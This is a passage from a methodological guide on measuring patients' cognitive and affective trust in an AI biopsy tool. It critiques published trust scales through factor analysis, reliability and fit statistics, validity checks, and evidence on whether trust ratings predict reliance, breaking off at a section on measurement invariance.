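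When factors are correlated, an orthogonal rotation produces misleading loadings because it treats them as independent. Wright and colleagues tried both orthogonal and oblique rotations on the Trust in Automation Scale. With one questionnaire per person and an orthogonal rotation, the item about harmful outcomes loaded at 0.73 on distrust and 0.43 on trust, so it appeared to measure both. With an oblique rotation, it loaded at 0.71 on distrust and below 0.3 on trust.

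Shang and colleagues used an oblique rotation and found a correlation of 0.78 between the two factors. When factors correlate this strongly, small loadings are easy to misread, because each loading in an oblique solution describes the item's relation to one factor with the other held constant. "Careless–Careful" loaded at 0.721 on the cognitive factor and 0.213 on the affective one, but its simple correlation with the affective factor is 0.213 + 0.78 × 0.721, or about 0.78. People who rated an assistant as more careful therefore also tended to report more affective trust in it.

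To choose items, researchers usually require a main loading of at least 0.4, a loading on any other factor (a cross-loading) below 0.3, and a clear gap between the two. Shang and colleagues also required the main loading to be at least twice the other. Six pairs failed:

- Harmful–Well-intentioned
- Unpromising–Promising
- Malicious–Benevolent
- Discouraging–Supportive
- Insincere–Sincere
- Unpleasant–Likable

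That left 18 cognitive pairs and nine affective ones. These thresholds are conventions, and a loading can easily cross one by chance. By the printed figures, "Impatient–Patient" should also have been removed, because its main loading of 0.577 is slightly less than twice its cross-loading of 0.291. Lai and colleagues required a gap of 0.20 between an item's two highest loadings, but one of their competence items had a gap of 0.17. They kept it because a second method of analysis gave a gap of 0.22 and because they needed it to cover competence properly. Their decision was reasonable, and they reported it openly.

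A more serious weakness is that the cross-loading rule removes whatever the components have in common. Most of the six discarded pairs concern goodwill or general appeal, which a person may treat as both a reason for trust and a feeling. Deleting them gives cleaner scores but makes cognitive and affective trust look more separate than they were in the original ratings. The hospital should report the factor correlation before and after deleting items, so that readers can see how much of the separation comes from the deletions.

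Both studies also provide evidence on whether integrity is cognitive or affective. The items "Dishonest–Honest" and "Unfair–Fair" loaded on Shang and colleagues' cognitive factor. Lai and colleagues' two integrity items and two of their three benevolence items loaded mainly with competence, and the researchers discarded all four.

Researchers often report the percentage of variance each factor explains, which is easy to misinterpret. It is roughly the sum of the squared loadings on a factor divided by the total number of items, so a factor with more items tends to have a higher percentage. Shang and colleagues report 43 per cent for cognitive trust and 23 per cent for affective trust, and they see this as consistent with their finding that cognitive scores predicted overall trust better. But their cognitive factor has twice as many items, so the two factors explain about the same amount per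 item.

The scenarios may have helped to create the two factors. Shang and colleagues wrote them to describe assistants as trustworthy or untrustworthy by varying either competence or warmth. If some people read about a warm assistant and others about a cold one, their ratings of "Caring" and "Empathetic" will rise and fall together even if everyone has the same general attitude to AI. The scenario conditions, together with controls such as age, explained 57 per cent of the variance in cognitive scores and 59 per cent in affective scores. Patients who all encounter the same biopsy tool differ for other reasons, so their ratings could have a different structure. The hospital should run its factor analysis on its own patients' ratings of the tool.

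### Alpha, omega and redundant items

After choosing items, researchers check whether each set gives consistent scores. Most report Cronbach's alpha, and many now add McDonald's omega. For a scale of k items, the formulas are:

alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

omega = (sum of the loadings)² ÷ [(sum of the loadings)² + sum of the error variances]

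The three comfort items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have covariances that sum to 1.46. If each item has a variance of 1, the total score has a variance of 3 + 2 × 1.46 = 5.92, and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3 ÷ 5.92) = 0.740. The loadings sum to 2.1 and the error variances to 1.51, so omega is 2.1² ÷ (2.1² + 1.51) = 0.745.

Alpha is slightly lower than omega because it equals the true reliability only when all the loadings are equal. Omega allows the loadings to differ, but its accuracy depends on the factor model that supplies them. The difference is often tiny. Lai and colleagues found alphas of 0.727, 0.858 and 0.869 for their three components, and no omega differed from its alpha by more than 0.003. Both coefficients are too high when the items share errors, for instance because of similar wording.

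The usual rule is that alpha should be at least 0.7 or 0.8. Researchers pay less attention to the upper end, where values above about 0.95 suggest that some items are near-duplicates. Shang and colleagues report 0.98 for the cognitive scale and 0.96 for the affective scale. With 18 items, an alpha of 0.98 implies an average correlation of about 0.73 between items, and the average for the affective scale is nearly the same. With that correlation, a scale of only five items would have an alpha of 0.93, so respondents mark 13 more pairs to raise alpha by 0.05.

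Some of the cognitive pairs are close in meaning, such as "Unreliable–Reliable" and "Undependable–Dependable", or "Incompetent–Competent" and "Amateur–Proficient". Wright and colleagues, using one questionnaire per person, found that the Trust in Automation Scale's items on dependability and reliability correlated at 0.93, and concluded that several of the scale's items are too similar to add anything. Asking a patient nearly the same question twice mostly measures her consistency. The scenarios probably also raised Shang and colleagues' alphas, since a description of a hopeless assistant lowers every rating.

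For the biopsy tool, five cognitive items on different qualities, such as accuracy, consistency and clear explanations, would be better than 18 that mostly repeat each other. Their alpha would be lower, but the score would cover more of what cognitive trust means.

### Testing the factors on new people

An exploratory analysis fits chance patterns in its sample as well as the real structure, and deleting items makes this worse because some items fail only by chance. Researchers therefore run a confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) on people who were not in the exploratory sample. The number of factors can change between samples, and researchers disagree, for example, about how many the Emotional Trust in AI Scale has. Lai and colleagues ran their survey in two waves. They used 455 people from the first wave for the exploratory analysis, settled on ten items and three factors, and tested that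 structure on 479 people from the second. Both waves came from the same survey platform, so the test used new people but not a different kind of person. The hospital could split its patients at random, but its test would have the same limitation.

Confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed covariances. Chi-square (χ²) measures the remaining mismatch and grows with the number of responses (N). If the model is correct, chi-square should be close to the degrees of freedom (df), the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of quantities the model estimates. Two of the usual fit measures also use a baseline model in which the items are unrelated.

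| Measure | Calculation | Usual standard | Shang and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (CFI) | 1 − (χ² − df) ÷ (baseline χ² − baseline df) | 0.95 or more | 0.920 | 0.967 |
| Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) | (baseline χ²/df − model χ²/df) ÷ (baseline χ²/df − 1) | 0.95 or more | 0.914 | 0.953 |
| Root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) | √[(χ² − df) ÷ (df × N)] | Below 0.06 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
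| Standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) | Square root of the average squared gap between observed and predicted correlations | 0.08 or less | 0.046 | 0.040 |

Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler derived these standards in 1999 from simulations of 15 items and three factors, and they do not transfer well to other questionnaires. CFI and TLI depend on how badly the baseline model fits, so they can look good merely because the items correlate strongly. RMSEA is unstable for short scales, and *Evaluating SEM Model Fit with Small Degrees of Freedom* recommends relying more on SRMR and CFI when there are few degrees of freedom. A model with two factors of three items each has only 8. In a sample of 200 patients, a perfectly correct model of such a scale would miss the RMSEA standard about 9 per cent of the time. SRMR has no penalty for complexity, so adding parameters to a model nearly always improves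 its SRMR.

These figures also depend on the estimation method. Those in the table come from maximum likelihood, which treats ratings as continuous measurements. Other methods treat the steps of a rating scale as ordered categories, which is more realistic but tends to make the fit look better. When Lai and colleagues fitted a one-factor model that clearly did not suit their data, its CFI was 0.767 with maximum likelihood and 0.881 with a categorical method.

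Shang and colleagues' adjusted fit figures are more believable than their unadjusted ones. The adjusted CFI and RMSEA were 0.998 and 0.035 for the categorical method, and 0.941 and 0.071 for maximum likelihood. Without the adjustment, the categorical method gave a CFI of 1.000 and an RMSEA of zero, which they call excellent. However, its chi-square was 251 with 494 degrees of freedom, which is implausibly low because a correct model should give about 494, give or take 31. This suggests that the unadjusted statistic did not follow the distribution that the test assumes.

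Good fit is also weak evidence that two scores are worth having unless the researcher compares the model with a one-factor alternative. Lai and colleagues did this, and their one-factor model fitted far worse than their three-factor model, whose CFI was 0.967. Shang and colleagues say they compared their model with a one-factor baseline, but their baseline has 528 degrees of freedom, the number for a 33-item model with no factors. A one-factor model would have 495. They therefore did not report the one-factor comparison, which is the most important one when two factors correlate at 0.78.

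### Checking a published CFA from its degrees of freedom

Readers can use the degrees of freedom to check which model researchers fitted, without seeing the data. For p items there are p × (p + 1) ÷ 2 variances and covariances. *Determining the Number of Degrees of Freedom* (2007) explains that the degrees of freedom are this number minus the number of quantities the model estimates freely. A model with two correlated factors usually estimates one loading and one error variance for each item, plus the correlation between the factors. The number of respondents does not affect the degrees of freedom, as a developer of the statistics program Mplus explains in the forum thread *Degrees of freedom*.

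| | 27 items | 33 items |
|---|---|---|
| Variances and covariances | 378 | 561 |
| Estimated quantities | 27 + 27 + 1 = 55 | 33 + 33 + 1 = 67 |
| Degrees of freedom | 323 | 494 |

Shang and colleagues report 494 degrees of freedom. A model of their final 27 items could not have that many, because 27 items have only 378 variances and covariances. The figure exactly matches a model of the original 33 pairs, including the six that the researchers had already discarded.

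The printed figures also show roughly how many responses went into the analysis. Rearranging the RMSEA formula gives N = (χ² − df) ÷ (df × RMSEA²). With a chi-square of 1506.171 and an RMSEA of 0.082, N is about 305, or between 302 and 308 allowing for rounding. Shang and colleagues describe the CFA as part of a later experiment with two chatbots, which produced 88 responses. With 88 responses, the same chi-square would have given an RMSEA of 0.15. In the exploratory study, 151 people each rated two scenarios, giving 302 responses.

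A misprint in the degrees of freedom cannot explain this, because 494 and 528 degrees of freedom reproduce the published CFI of 0.920 and TLI of 0.914, while the values for 27 items give 0.907 and 0.899. Bartlett's test, which checks whether the items correlate at all, links the baseline chi-square more directly to the exploratory data. Shang and colleagues ran it before the exploratory analysis and obtained 12,574. Bartlett's statistic and the baseline chi-square are the same measure of correlation multiplied by slightly different numbers, which are 289.17 and 302 respectively for 33 items and 302 responses. Multiplying the baseline chi-square of 13,132.525 by 289.17 ÷ 302 gives 12,574.

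The printed figures therefore indicate that the confirmatory analysis reused the exploratory data and the unreduced set of items. This may be a mix-up of output files. Even so, the published fit figures are not an independent test of the two factors and do not describe the 27-item scale. The final scale might fit better, since the six discarded pairs were the ones that did not load cleanly on one factor.

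These calculations use the manuscript posted in November 2024. The paper appeared that October in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society, and anyone citing the confirmatory result should first check it against that version.

Mismatches of this kind are common. Cortina, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Degrees of freedom in SEM*, examined 784 models from 75 papers in leading journals. They could recalculate the degrees of freedom for about three-quarters of the models, and only 62 per cent of those matched the published figure. A mismatch is not always a mistake, because researchers sometimes let the errors of two similar items correlate, which uses up one degree of freedom, but they should report this. The hospital can avoid the confusion by publishing the number of items, the number of responses and every quantity its model estimates.

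### Two ratings from one person

Even in the exploratory analysis, Shang and colleagues' 302 responses were not independent, because each participant gave two. Someone who tends to give high marks will do so both times, and each participant read two scenarios with the same level of trustworthiness, which also made the two responses alike. In the models Shang and colleagues fitted to the scores, the scenario conditions, the controls and stable differences between people account for about 83 per cent of the variance. Most of that was the same for a person's two responses, so the two scores would correlate at roughly 0.8. For estimating an average, 302 such responses are worth about 302 ÷ 1.8 = 168 independent ones. An analysis that ignores this makes the loadings look more precise than they are and sets the threshold in parallel analysis too low.

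The same study partly addresses this problem. Each participant rated two scenarios, one with a human assistant and one with an AI, and Shang and colleagues repeated the exploratory analysis on the AI ratings alone. With one response per person, the analysis produced the same two factors with similar loadings. This is better evidence for the two-factor structure than the CFA, although 151 people is a small sample for 27 items.

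Repeated ratings can also mislead about how the components are related, because the components can be related differently across people than within one person over time. Suppose the tool gives two patients a wrong result between their first and second appointments, and a nurse spends extra time reassuring both.

| | Cognitive trust | Affective trust |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, first appointment | 6 | 5 |
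| Patient A, second appointment | 5 | 6 |
| Patient B, first appointment | 3 | 2 |
| Patient B, second appointment | 2 | 3 |

The two scores correlate at 0.8 across all four rows, so a factor analysis might suggest that one score is enough. Within each patient, however, affective trust rose as cognitive trust fell. A hospital that combined the two scores into one would see no change in either patient.

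Analyzing one questionnaire per person instead of all of them can change how separate the factors look. In Wright and colleagues' data, with the distrust ratings reversed, the trust and distrust factors correlated at 0.69 with one questionnaire per person but at 0.56 with all 503 questionnaires. Part of the drop may come from the mix of studies, since one study with 28 participants supplied 213 of the 503.

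Shaw and Flake (2023), in *Multilevel Measurement Models*, treat repeated trials within a person as clustered data, like pupils within a class. Multilevel factor analysis separates the two kinds of variation:

rating = intercept + (loading between people × the person's usual trust) + (loading within people × today's departure from it) + errors

Ignoring the clusters can also suggest factors that are not there. Strauss and Preacher, in *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, argue that unmodelled clustering may partly explain why researchers so often prefer models with a general factor that affects every item. In repeated trust ratings, such a factor might reflect only people's habits in filling in questionnaires.

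Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, applied this method to 129 students from four flight-simulator experiments. The students worked with an imperfect alarm system and rated it more than once on two questionnaires, the Trust in Automation Scale and one that Eric Chancey and colleagues adapted from Madsen and Gregor's scale. The second measures trust in what a system does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). Yamani and colleagues modeled the same factors between and within people. Their results supported separate trust and distrust factors in the first questionnaire and three separate factors in the second.

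The two questionnaires were only weakly related. Trust scores on the Trust in Automation Scale predicted all three of the other questionnaire's factors, with small to medium effects, but distrust scores predicted none of them. Researchers using different "trust" questionnaires for the same alarm system could therefore reach different conclusions. The students averaged about 21 years old and the alarm system was simple, so the weak relationship may not hold for patients and a diagnostic tool. The study also does not show whether cognitive and affective trust are distinct within a person, because neither questionnaire has items about comfort.

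The simplest option is for the hospital to use one questionnaire per patient for both factor analyses. If it later follows patients across yearly skin checks, it will need a multilevel model and should report the correlation between cognitive and affective trust separately for differences between patients and changes within each patient.

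## Checking that the scores measure trust

A questionnaire can pass every test in a factor analysis and still measure something other than trust, such as a fondness for gadgets. To find out what the scores measure, the hospital has to compare them with the definition of trust, with other questionnaires, with deliberate changes to the AI tool and with what patients do. Researchers call the results of these comparisons validity evidence. A comparison is informative only if some possible result would count against the questionnaire.

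| Kind of evidence | Question for the hospital | Result that would count against the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the definition of trust and nothing else? | Experts find items irrelevant, or part of the definition has no items |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other measures of trust? | A weak correlation with an established trust questionnaire |
| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of other things? | A comfort score that closely tracks the competence score or the patient's mood |
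| Response to manipulation | Do the scores change when the tool becomes more or less trustworthy? | A failing tool scores as well as a good one, or a prettier screen raises scores as much as better accuracy |
| Prediction | Do people with higher scores rely on the tool more? | No relation with reliance, even over many free choices |

### Whether the items cover trust

The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice scale (TAIGHA) is a useful example because its developers attempted most of these checks in one project. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) argue that most trust questionnaires ask about a system's qualities instead of the respondent's own attitude. They wanted to measure how much a layperson trusts a particular piece of advice.

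The study defined trust as a willingness to follow an AI's health advice because one expects it to help, and distrust as a protective stance against advice that one expects to do harm. Each had a cognitive part (expecting good or bad health outcomes) and an affective part (feelings such as comfort or unease). The language model GPT-4.1 wrote 60 items from these definitions. Software then converted each item into numbers representing its meaning and removed items that nearly repeated others or did not consistently group with the same items, leaving 28.

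Ten researchers rated how relevant each item was. An item's content validity index is the share of experts who rate it quite or highly relevant. Kopka and colleagues dropped eight items that scored below 0.8, and then the ten that scored exactly 0.8. The remaining ten items averaged 0.99, but this average had to be high because every item scoring below 0.9 had been removed. Thirty laypeople then checked that the items were clear.

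| | Cognitive items | Affective items |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The advice should lead to better health; it will help me make good decisions | I feel comfortable following it; I feel a sense of trust toward it; I feel positive about relying on it |
| Distrust | Following the advice could pose health risks | I feel uncomfortable, distressed, tense or uneasy about it (four items) |

The experts judged each item's relevance, but nobody seems to have checked the balance of the final set. Seven of the ten items are about feelings, including four of the five distrust items, so the distrust score mostly measures discomfort. "I feel a sense of trust toward the AI's advice" counts as affective only because it begins with "I feel." Similar wording also swayed the experts whom Legood and colleagues consulted.

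In the clinic, answers to the distrust items may also reflect patients' worry about their health. A patient waiting to hear whether she has cancer may tick "tense" because she is worried about the spot on her arm, not the tool. The participants who tested TAIGHA judged other people's symptoms from written cases, so their answers cannot show how large this effect would be.

TAIGHA also has no separate cognitive and affective scores. Kopka and colleagues tested whether trust and distrust were separate factors, but not whether beliefs and feelings were. The hospital can use their comfort items, but it would need its own factor analysis to justify an affective score.

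### Agreement with other scales, and the HTMT ratio

In the main study, 385 adults in the United Kingdom filled in TAIGHA and several other questionnaires. The trust items correlated at 0.67 with the Trust in Automation Scale and at 0.53 with a measure of the propensity to trust technology. Kopka and colleagues counted any correlation above 0.3 as evidence that two questionnaires measure related concepts, and said that one above 0.9 would make a new questionnaire unnecessary. The 0.3 threshold is very lenient for two questionnaires on trust that the same person answers within minutes.

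Their discriminant test was also easy to pass, because it compared trust with things that are clearly different from it. TAIGHA's scores correlated at no more than 0.25 with measures of how smoothly people read, how capable they feel in general and how demanding they found the task. Kopka and colleagues left out the workload questionnaire's frustration item because they expected it to be related to trust. Including it would have been a harder test of whether items about distress measure distrust or just a bad mood.

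Cognitive and affective trust are easy to confuse with each other. To check whether they are distinct, researchers often use the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which compares the correlations between two sets of items with the correlations within each set. Suppose patients rate the biopsy tool on two cognitive and two affective items, and the ratings correlate as follows.

| | Accurate | Consistent | At ease | Reassured |
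|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Consistent | | 1 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| At ease | | | 1 | 0.49 |
| Reassured | | | | 1 |

The four correlations between a cognitive and an affective item average 0.42. The correlation inside the cognitive pair is 0.64, and inside the affective pair 0.49. The ratio is:

HTMT = 0.42 ÷ √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.42 ÷ 0.56 = 0.75

Items as noisy as these could not correlate much above 0.56 even if they all measured the same thing, so a correlation of 0.42 is stronger than it looks. HTMT estimates how strongly the two components would correlate without the noise. Jörg Henseler, Christian Ringle and Marko Sarstedt, who proposed the ratio in 2015, suggested an upper limit of 0.85, or 0.90 for very similar concepts. With a ratio of 0.75, the hospital could report two scores. If the correlations between the pairs averaged 0.53, the ratio would be 0.95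 and a second score would add little information.

The published correlations for TAIGHA imply an HTMT of about 0.85 between trust and distrust (ignoring the minus sign), which is at the stricter limit. The true figure may be higher because TAIGHA has the same wording problem as the Trust in Automation Scale, with all trust items worded positively and all distrust items worded negatively. This wording could also partly explain why two factors fitted the ratings clearly better than one.

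HTMT only shows whether two scores measure different things. A score for liking the tool and a score for liking the nurse could have a low HTMT, although neither measures trust in the tool.

### Whether each score follows its own kind of change

Researchers can also change the system and check whether the scores change too. Trust scores usually do when the change is large, as in the stories that McGrath and colleagues wrote about good and bad systems. Separate cognitive and affective scores have to meet a stricter test, because each should respond more to changes aimed at its own kind of trust than to changes aimed at the other.

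Shang and colleagues tried this with two chatbots called Echo and Nova. They recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 44, who each saw screenshots of a short conversation with each chatbot. In each conversation, a user said they had been feeling lonely and asked what to do. ChatGPT wrote the replies, which were meant to inspire high affective trust in Echo and low affective trust in Nova. Echo's affective score was 0.95 points higher than Nova's on a 7-point scale, but its cognitive score was also higher, by 0.80 points.

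Shang and colleagues take the larger affective shift as a sign that the affective scale is more sensitive here. But the two shifts differ by only 0.15 points, and their standard errors are 0.28 and 0.23. The cognitive shift was slightly larger relative to its standard error.

The result could therefore come from a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences every specific rating. Edward Thorndike described this in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence and leadership agreed implausibly well. If people liked Echo more, they would have rated it as both kinder and more competent. Shang and colleagues had predicted that both scores would rise, because the two kinds of trust usually go together, but general liking would also raise both.

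Another possible explanation is that participants were right to think the chatbot less competent, because one that answers a lonely person coldly is bad at its job. Warmth is not connected to accuracy in this way in a tool that reads photographs of skin.

To build the scale, Shang and colleagues used scenarios that varied either the assistant's competence or its warmth. These scenarios provide the best reply to the halo objection. The table gives the difference between the trustworthy and untrustworthy versions, on a scale from −2 to 2.

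| What the scenario varied | Change in cognitive score | Change in affective score |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.06 | +1.34 |
| Warmth | +1.52 | +2.26 |

The cognitive score moved more when competence varied, and the affective score moved more when warmth varied. If general liking alone drove both scores, they would have moved in the same proportion in both cases, so respondents were distinguishing between the two kinds of trust. However, each change also moved the other score about two-thirds as much as the score it mainly affected.

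A weakness of this evidence is that the scenarios described the assistant in words much like the adjectives that participants then rated. Someone who reads that an assistant is sensitive to a patient's feelings can tick "Sensitive" without feeling anything toward the assistant. The crossover shows that people can tell a competent assistant from a warm one, but it does not show that they hold two kinds of trust.

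In a later experiment, Shang and colleagues varied the two kinds of cue independently. They assigned 180 people to four groups and analysed data from 168. Each person read two conversations written by ChatGPT, one about a Wi-Fi problem and one about a conflict with another person, and then rated the assistant and their general trust in it. The table gives general trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, relative to the group that saw neither kind of cue.

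| | Few affective cues | Many affective cues |
|---|---|---|
| Few cognitive cues | 0 | +1.68 |
| Many cognitive cues | +2.73 | +2.68 |

Affective cues raised general trust by 1.68 points when cognitive cues were weak, and made no difference when cognitive cues were strong. Shang and colleagues conclude that emotional appeals matter mainly when people have little reason to trust a system's competence, and they warn that such appeals could lead people to trust systems too much. At the hospital, a reassuring manner could therefore lead patients to trust a poor tool.

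The pattern holds for the four groups but not for the scores. When Shang and colleagues predicted general trust from the affective and cognitive scores, the interaction between them was close to zero (0.018, standard error 0.039). One possible reason is that affective cues also raised the cognitive score in the group with weak cognitive cues, as they had for Echo. The published tests show that each score responded to its own cues, but not how much it responded to the other kind. Knowing that would help settle the halo question.

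To check whether their affective scale measured something different from moral trust, Shang and colleagues also had the same 168 people rate the assistant on the ethical and sincere items from the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. In a factor analysis, eight of the nine affective items grouped together, along with "Sincere" from the moral scale. Seven of the cognitive items formed one factor, while six, including "Consistent" and "Careful", joined moral items such as "Ethical" and "Candid" in another. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the affective items form a distinct scale than that the cognitive items form a single scale.

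The hospital could run a cleaner test by showing some patients the tool's accuracy record, having a nurse talk with others about their worries, and giving the remaining patients both or neither. It could also give some patients a more attractive screen with identical advice. If the screen raised the cognitive score as much as the accuracy record did, the score would mostly be measuring how much patients liked the tool.

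### Whether affective trust adds to prediction

Common-method bias, a problem similar to halo, is extra correlation between two ratings that occurs because the same person gave both in the same way at the same time. A generous mood, a habit of ticking high numbers or a wish to seem consistent pushes both ratings in the same direction.

Just after people had rated their trust in a system, McGrath and colleagues asked how far they agreed with statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". For the medical diagnosis app, a model containing the trust score, the version of the story and personal characteristics explained 88 per cent of the variance in these answers. Without the trust score, it explained 64 per cent. Few psychological measures predict anything that well, partly because the trust and intention items are nearly the same question on nearly the same scale.

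Most of the evidence that affective trust adds to cognitive trust comes from using the two scores to predict another rating of trust by the same person. In Shang and colleagues' three studies, each extra point on the affective scale went with 0.25, 0.49 and 0.38 more points of general trust when the cognitive score was held constant. The figures for the cognitive scale were 0.88, 0.55 and 0.87. The affective score improved the prediction in all three studies, but general trust was itself a rating, made minutes later, of how much the person trusted the assistant.

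*Psychological determinants of trust and reliance on automated decision-support systems* also reports a relation among survey answers, in which affective trust links people's judgements of a system to their intention to rely on it.

The dissertation *Understanding affective trust in AI* found perceived benevolence associated with comfort in 21 of 24 tests. This links affective trust to something besides cognitive trust, but does not show that affective trust predicts behaviour. The dissertation's experiments were less encouraging than its surveys. Telling people that an AI was intended for human welfare did not make them see it as more benevolent, and calling it "augmented intelligence" changed neither perceived benevolence nor comfort. The association may be causal, but the experiments could not test this because they did not change perceived benevolence.

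A larger study, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), found that affective trust added almost nothing. In the study, 1,256 people asked a chatbot for investment advice. The chatbot had a human or robotic name, picture and manner of speaking. Participants then rated how human it seemed, their cognitive and affective trust in it, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

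People with more cognitive trust perceived less risk. Adding affective trust to the model increased the variance it explained from 5.7 to 6.0 per cent, but more affective trust went with slightly more perceived risk. This link was no longer reliable after accounting for how much people thought they knew about finance. The abstract says that human-likeness lowers perceived risk by raising both kinds of trust, but the results support this only for cognitive trust.

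The study also shows why correlations among ratings need careful interpretation. Perceived human-likeness correlated at 0.59 with affective trust, but the chatbot's randomly assigned names, pictures and manners had no reliable effect on either kind of trust. Measuring human-likeness and trust by the same method could have inflated the correlation. The cues may also have been too weak. They accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the variance in how human the chatbot seemed, so any resulting effect on trust would be hard to detect.

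Affective trust behaved differently from cognitive trust here, which is some evidence that the two are distinct. Their correlation was only 0.45, well below the factor correlation of 0.78 in Shang and colleagues' scale, although only the 0.78 is corrected for noise.

### How well trust ratings predict reliance

To test properly whether trust scores predict behavior, researchers have to observe what people do. Kopka and colleagues gave each participant a short description of a patient's symptoms and asked whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait at home. Participants then read advice from an AI model and chose again. Kopka and colleagues counted switching to the AI's recommendation as reliance, which was possible only for the 146 participants whose first choice differed from it.

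| Score | Correlation with switching | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| TAIGHA distrust | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| Trust in Automation Scale | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

If half of these people switched, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that about 65 per cent of the more trusting half switched, compared with 35 per cent of the less trusting half. A difference of that size is useful for predicting what a group will do, but it predicts any one patient's choice poorly.

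Kopka and colleagues conclude that a questionnaire written for health advice predicts reliance better than a general one, but the evidence is only suggestive. A standard test for comparing two correlations from the same people gives a p-value of about 0.09, assuming that the two questionnaires were as strongly correlated in this subgroup as in the whole sample. Kopka and colleagues also say that affective items were important for predicting behaviour, but they do not report separate correlations for the cognitive and affective items.

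Participants rated their trust after making the second choice, so those who had just switched may have felt they ought to report comfort with the advice. Most TAIGHA items mention following or relying on advice, so this effect would influence TAIGHA scores more than scores on the older scale. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a design that avoids this effect, in which users solve a series of problems with an AI and the researchers compare the trust reported after one problem with whether the user accepts the AI's answer to the next. It also cites earlier work in which the propensity to trust did not predict reliance, which agrees with the last row of the table.

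The most relevant evidence for a biopsy tool comes from dermatologists using AI decision support. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained 5.8 per cent of the variance in how far about 220 dermatologists moved toward the AI's advice. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.24, the same as Kopka and colleagues found for the Trust in Automation Scale.

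Dermatologists with more trust were more likely to accept correct advice after a wrong first answer, but also more likely to give up a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Trust reportedly explained 24.1 and 21 per cent of the variance in these outcomes, but the test statistics imply about 6 and 4 per cent, so the published figures are probably correlations printed as percentages.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a higher correlation, 0.425, between trust and following the AI's advice. But the correlations within its three groups, which saw different explanations or none, are all negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). All four figures can be right only if differences between the groups account for more than half of the variation in both trust and following the advice. Changing the explanation is unlikely to have such a large effect, so at least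 one sign is probably wrong, and the study is weak evidence either way.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation in general. They found that the average correlation between trust and dependence across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

### Why a valid score can predict behaviour weakly

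A trust rating sums up a broad impression, while reliance is a separate decision in each case, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out. One decision also depends on much that has nothing to do with the person's general tendency to rely on the tool, such as how worrying this spot looks or how long the wait for a biopsy is. Suppose that only 30 per cent of the variance in a single decision reflects that tendency, that trust truly correlates with the tendency at 0.6, and that the trust score has a reliability of 0.94. The expected correlation between the score and the decision is then:

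0.6 × √(0.94 × 0.3) = 0.32

This is close to what Kopka and colleagues found, even though the true relationship in the example is strong. Averaging ten decisions per person would raise the expected correlation to about 0.52. A hospital that records one biopsy decision per patient should therefore expect a weak correlation even with a good scale.

Reliance can also change while trust ratings stay the same. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an automated aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent during the task for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Participants' use of the aid followed its reliability, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ. People may notice that an aid is failing and stop using it before they revise their general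 opinion of it. The result is also a reason to doubt the ratings, because a trust score ought to fall eventually when a system gets worse.

*Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of studies of AI advice, found that people who report less trust do not consistently reduce their reliance to match. It also notes that relatively few studies measured behaviour after a system's performance got worse, so researchers know less about this than the number of trust studies suggests.

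The hospital can make its own test fairer by asking patients for an initial decision before showing them the tool's advice, measuring trust after the advice but before the final decision, and recording decisions over several yearly skin checks. It should also note when the dermatologist effectively made the choice, because such a decision is weak evidence of the patient's trust. If trust scores were still unrelated to patients' own decisions, the hospital would have good reason to doubt the scale.

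## Testing whether a scale works the same way in different groups

Suppose the hospital gives its patients four comfort items, each rated from 1 to 7, and younger patients average 4.35 while older patients average 3.95. Older patients may really have less affective trust in the biopsy tool, but the gap could have other causes:

- Older patients read an item differently. To an 80-year-old with a stiff shoulder, "I feel relaxed while the tool scans my skin" may be a question about holding still.
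- They use the rating scale differently, for instance by avoiding the highest numbers.
- Many of them filled in a Spanish version, and the translator made one statement stronger than it was in English.
- The hospital recruited younger patients through a skin-checking app and older patients at a cancer clinic, so the groups differ in more than age.

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, warn that advanced statistics cannot fully make up for a questionnaire that works differently across groups. Statistical tests can detect a misread or mistranslated item, but they are much worse at detecting a different style of answering, and they cannot show that the hospital recruited different kinds of people.

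### What has to be equal

To compare groups, researchers let each group have its own version of the factor model:

rating = group's intercept + group's loading × person's trust + error

Errors average out in a large group, so a group's average rating on an item is its intercept plus its loading times its average trust. With zero set at the younger patients' average trust, this gives for every item:

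older average − younger average = (older intercept − younger intercept) + older loading × older patients' average trust

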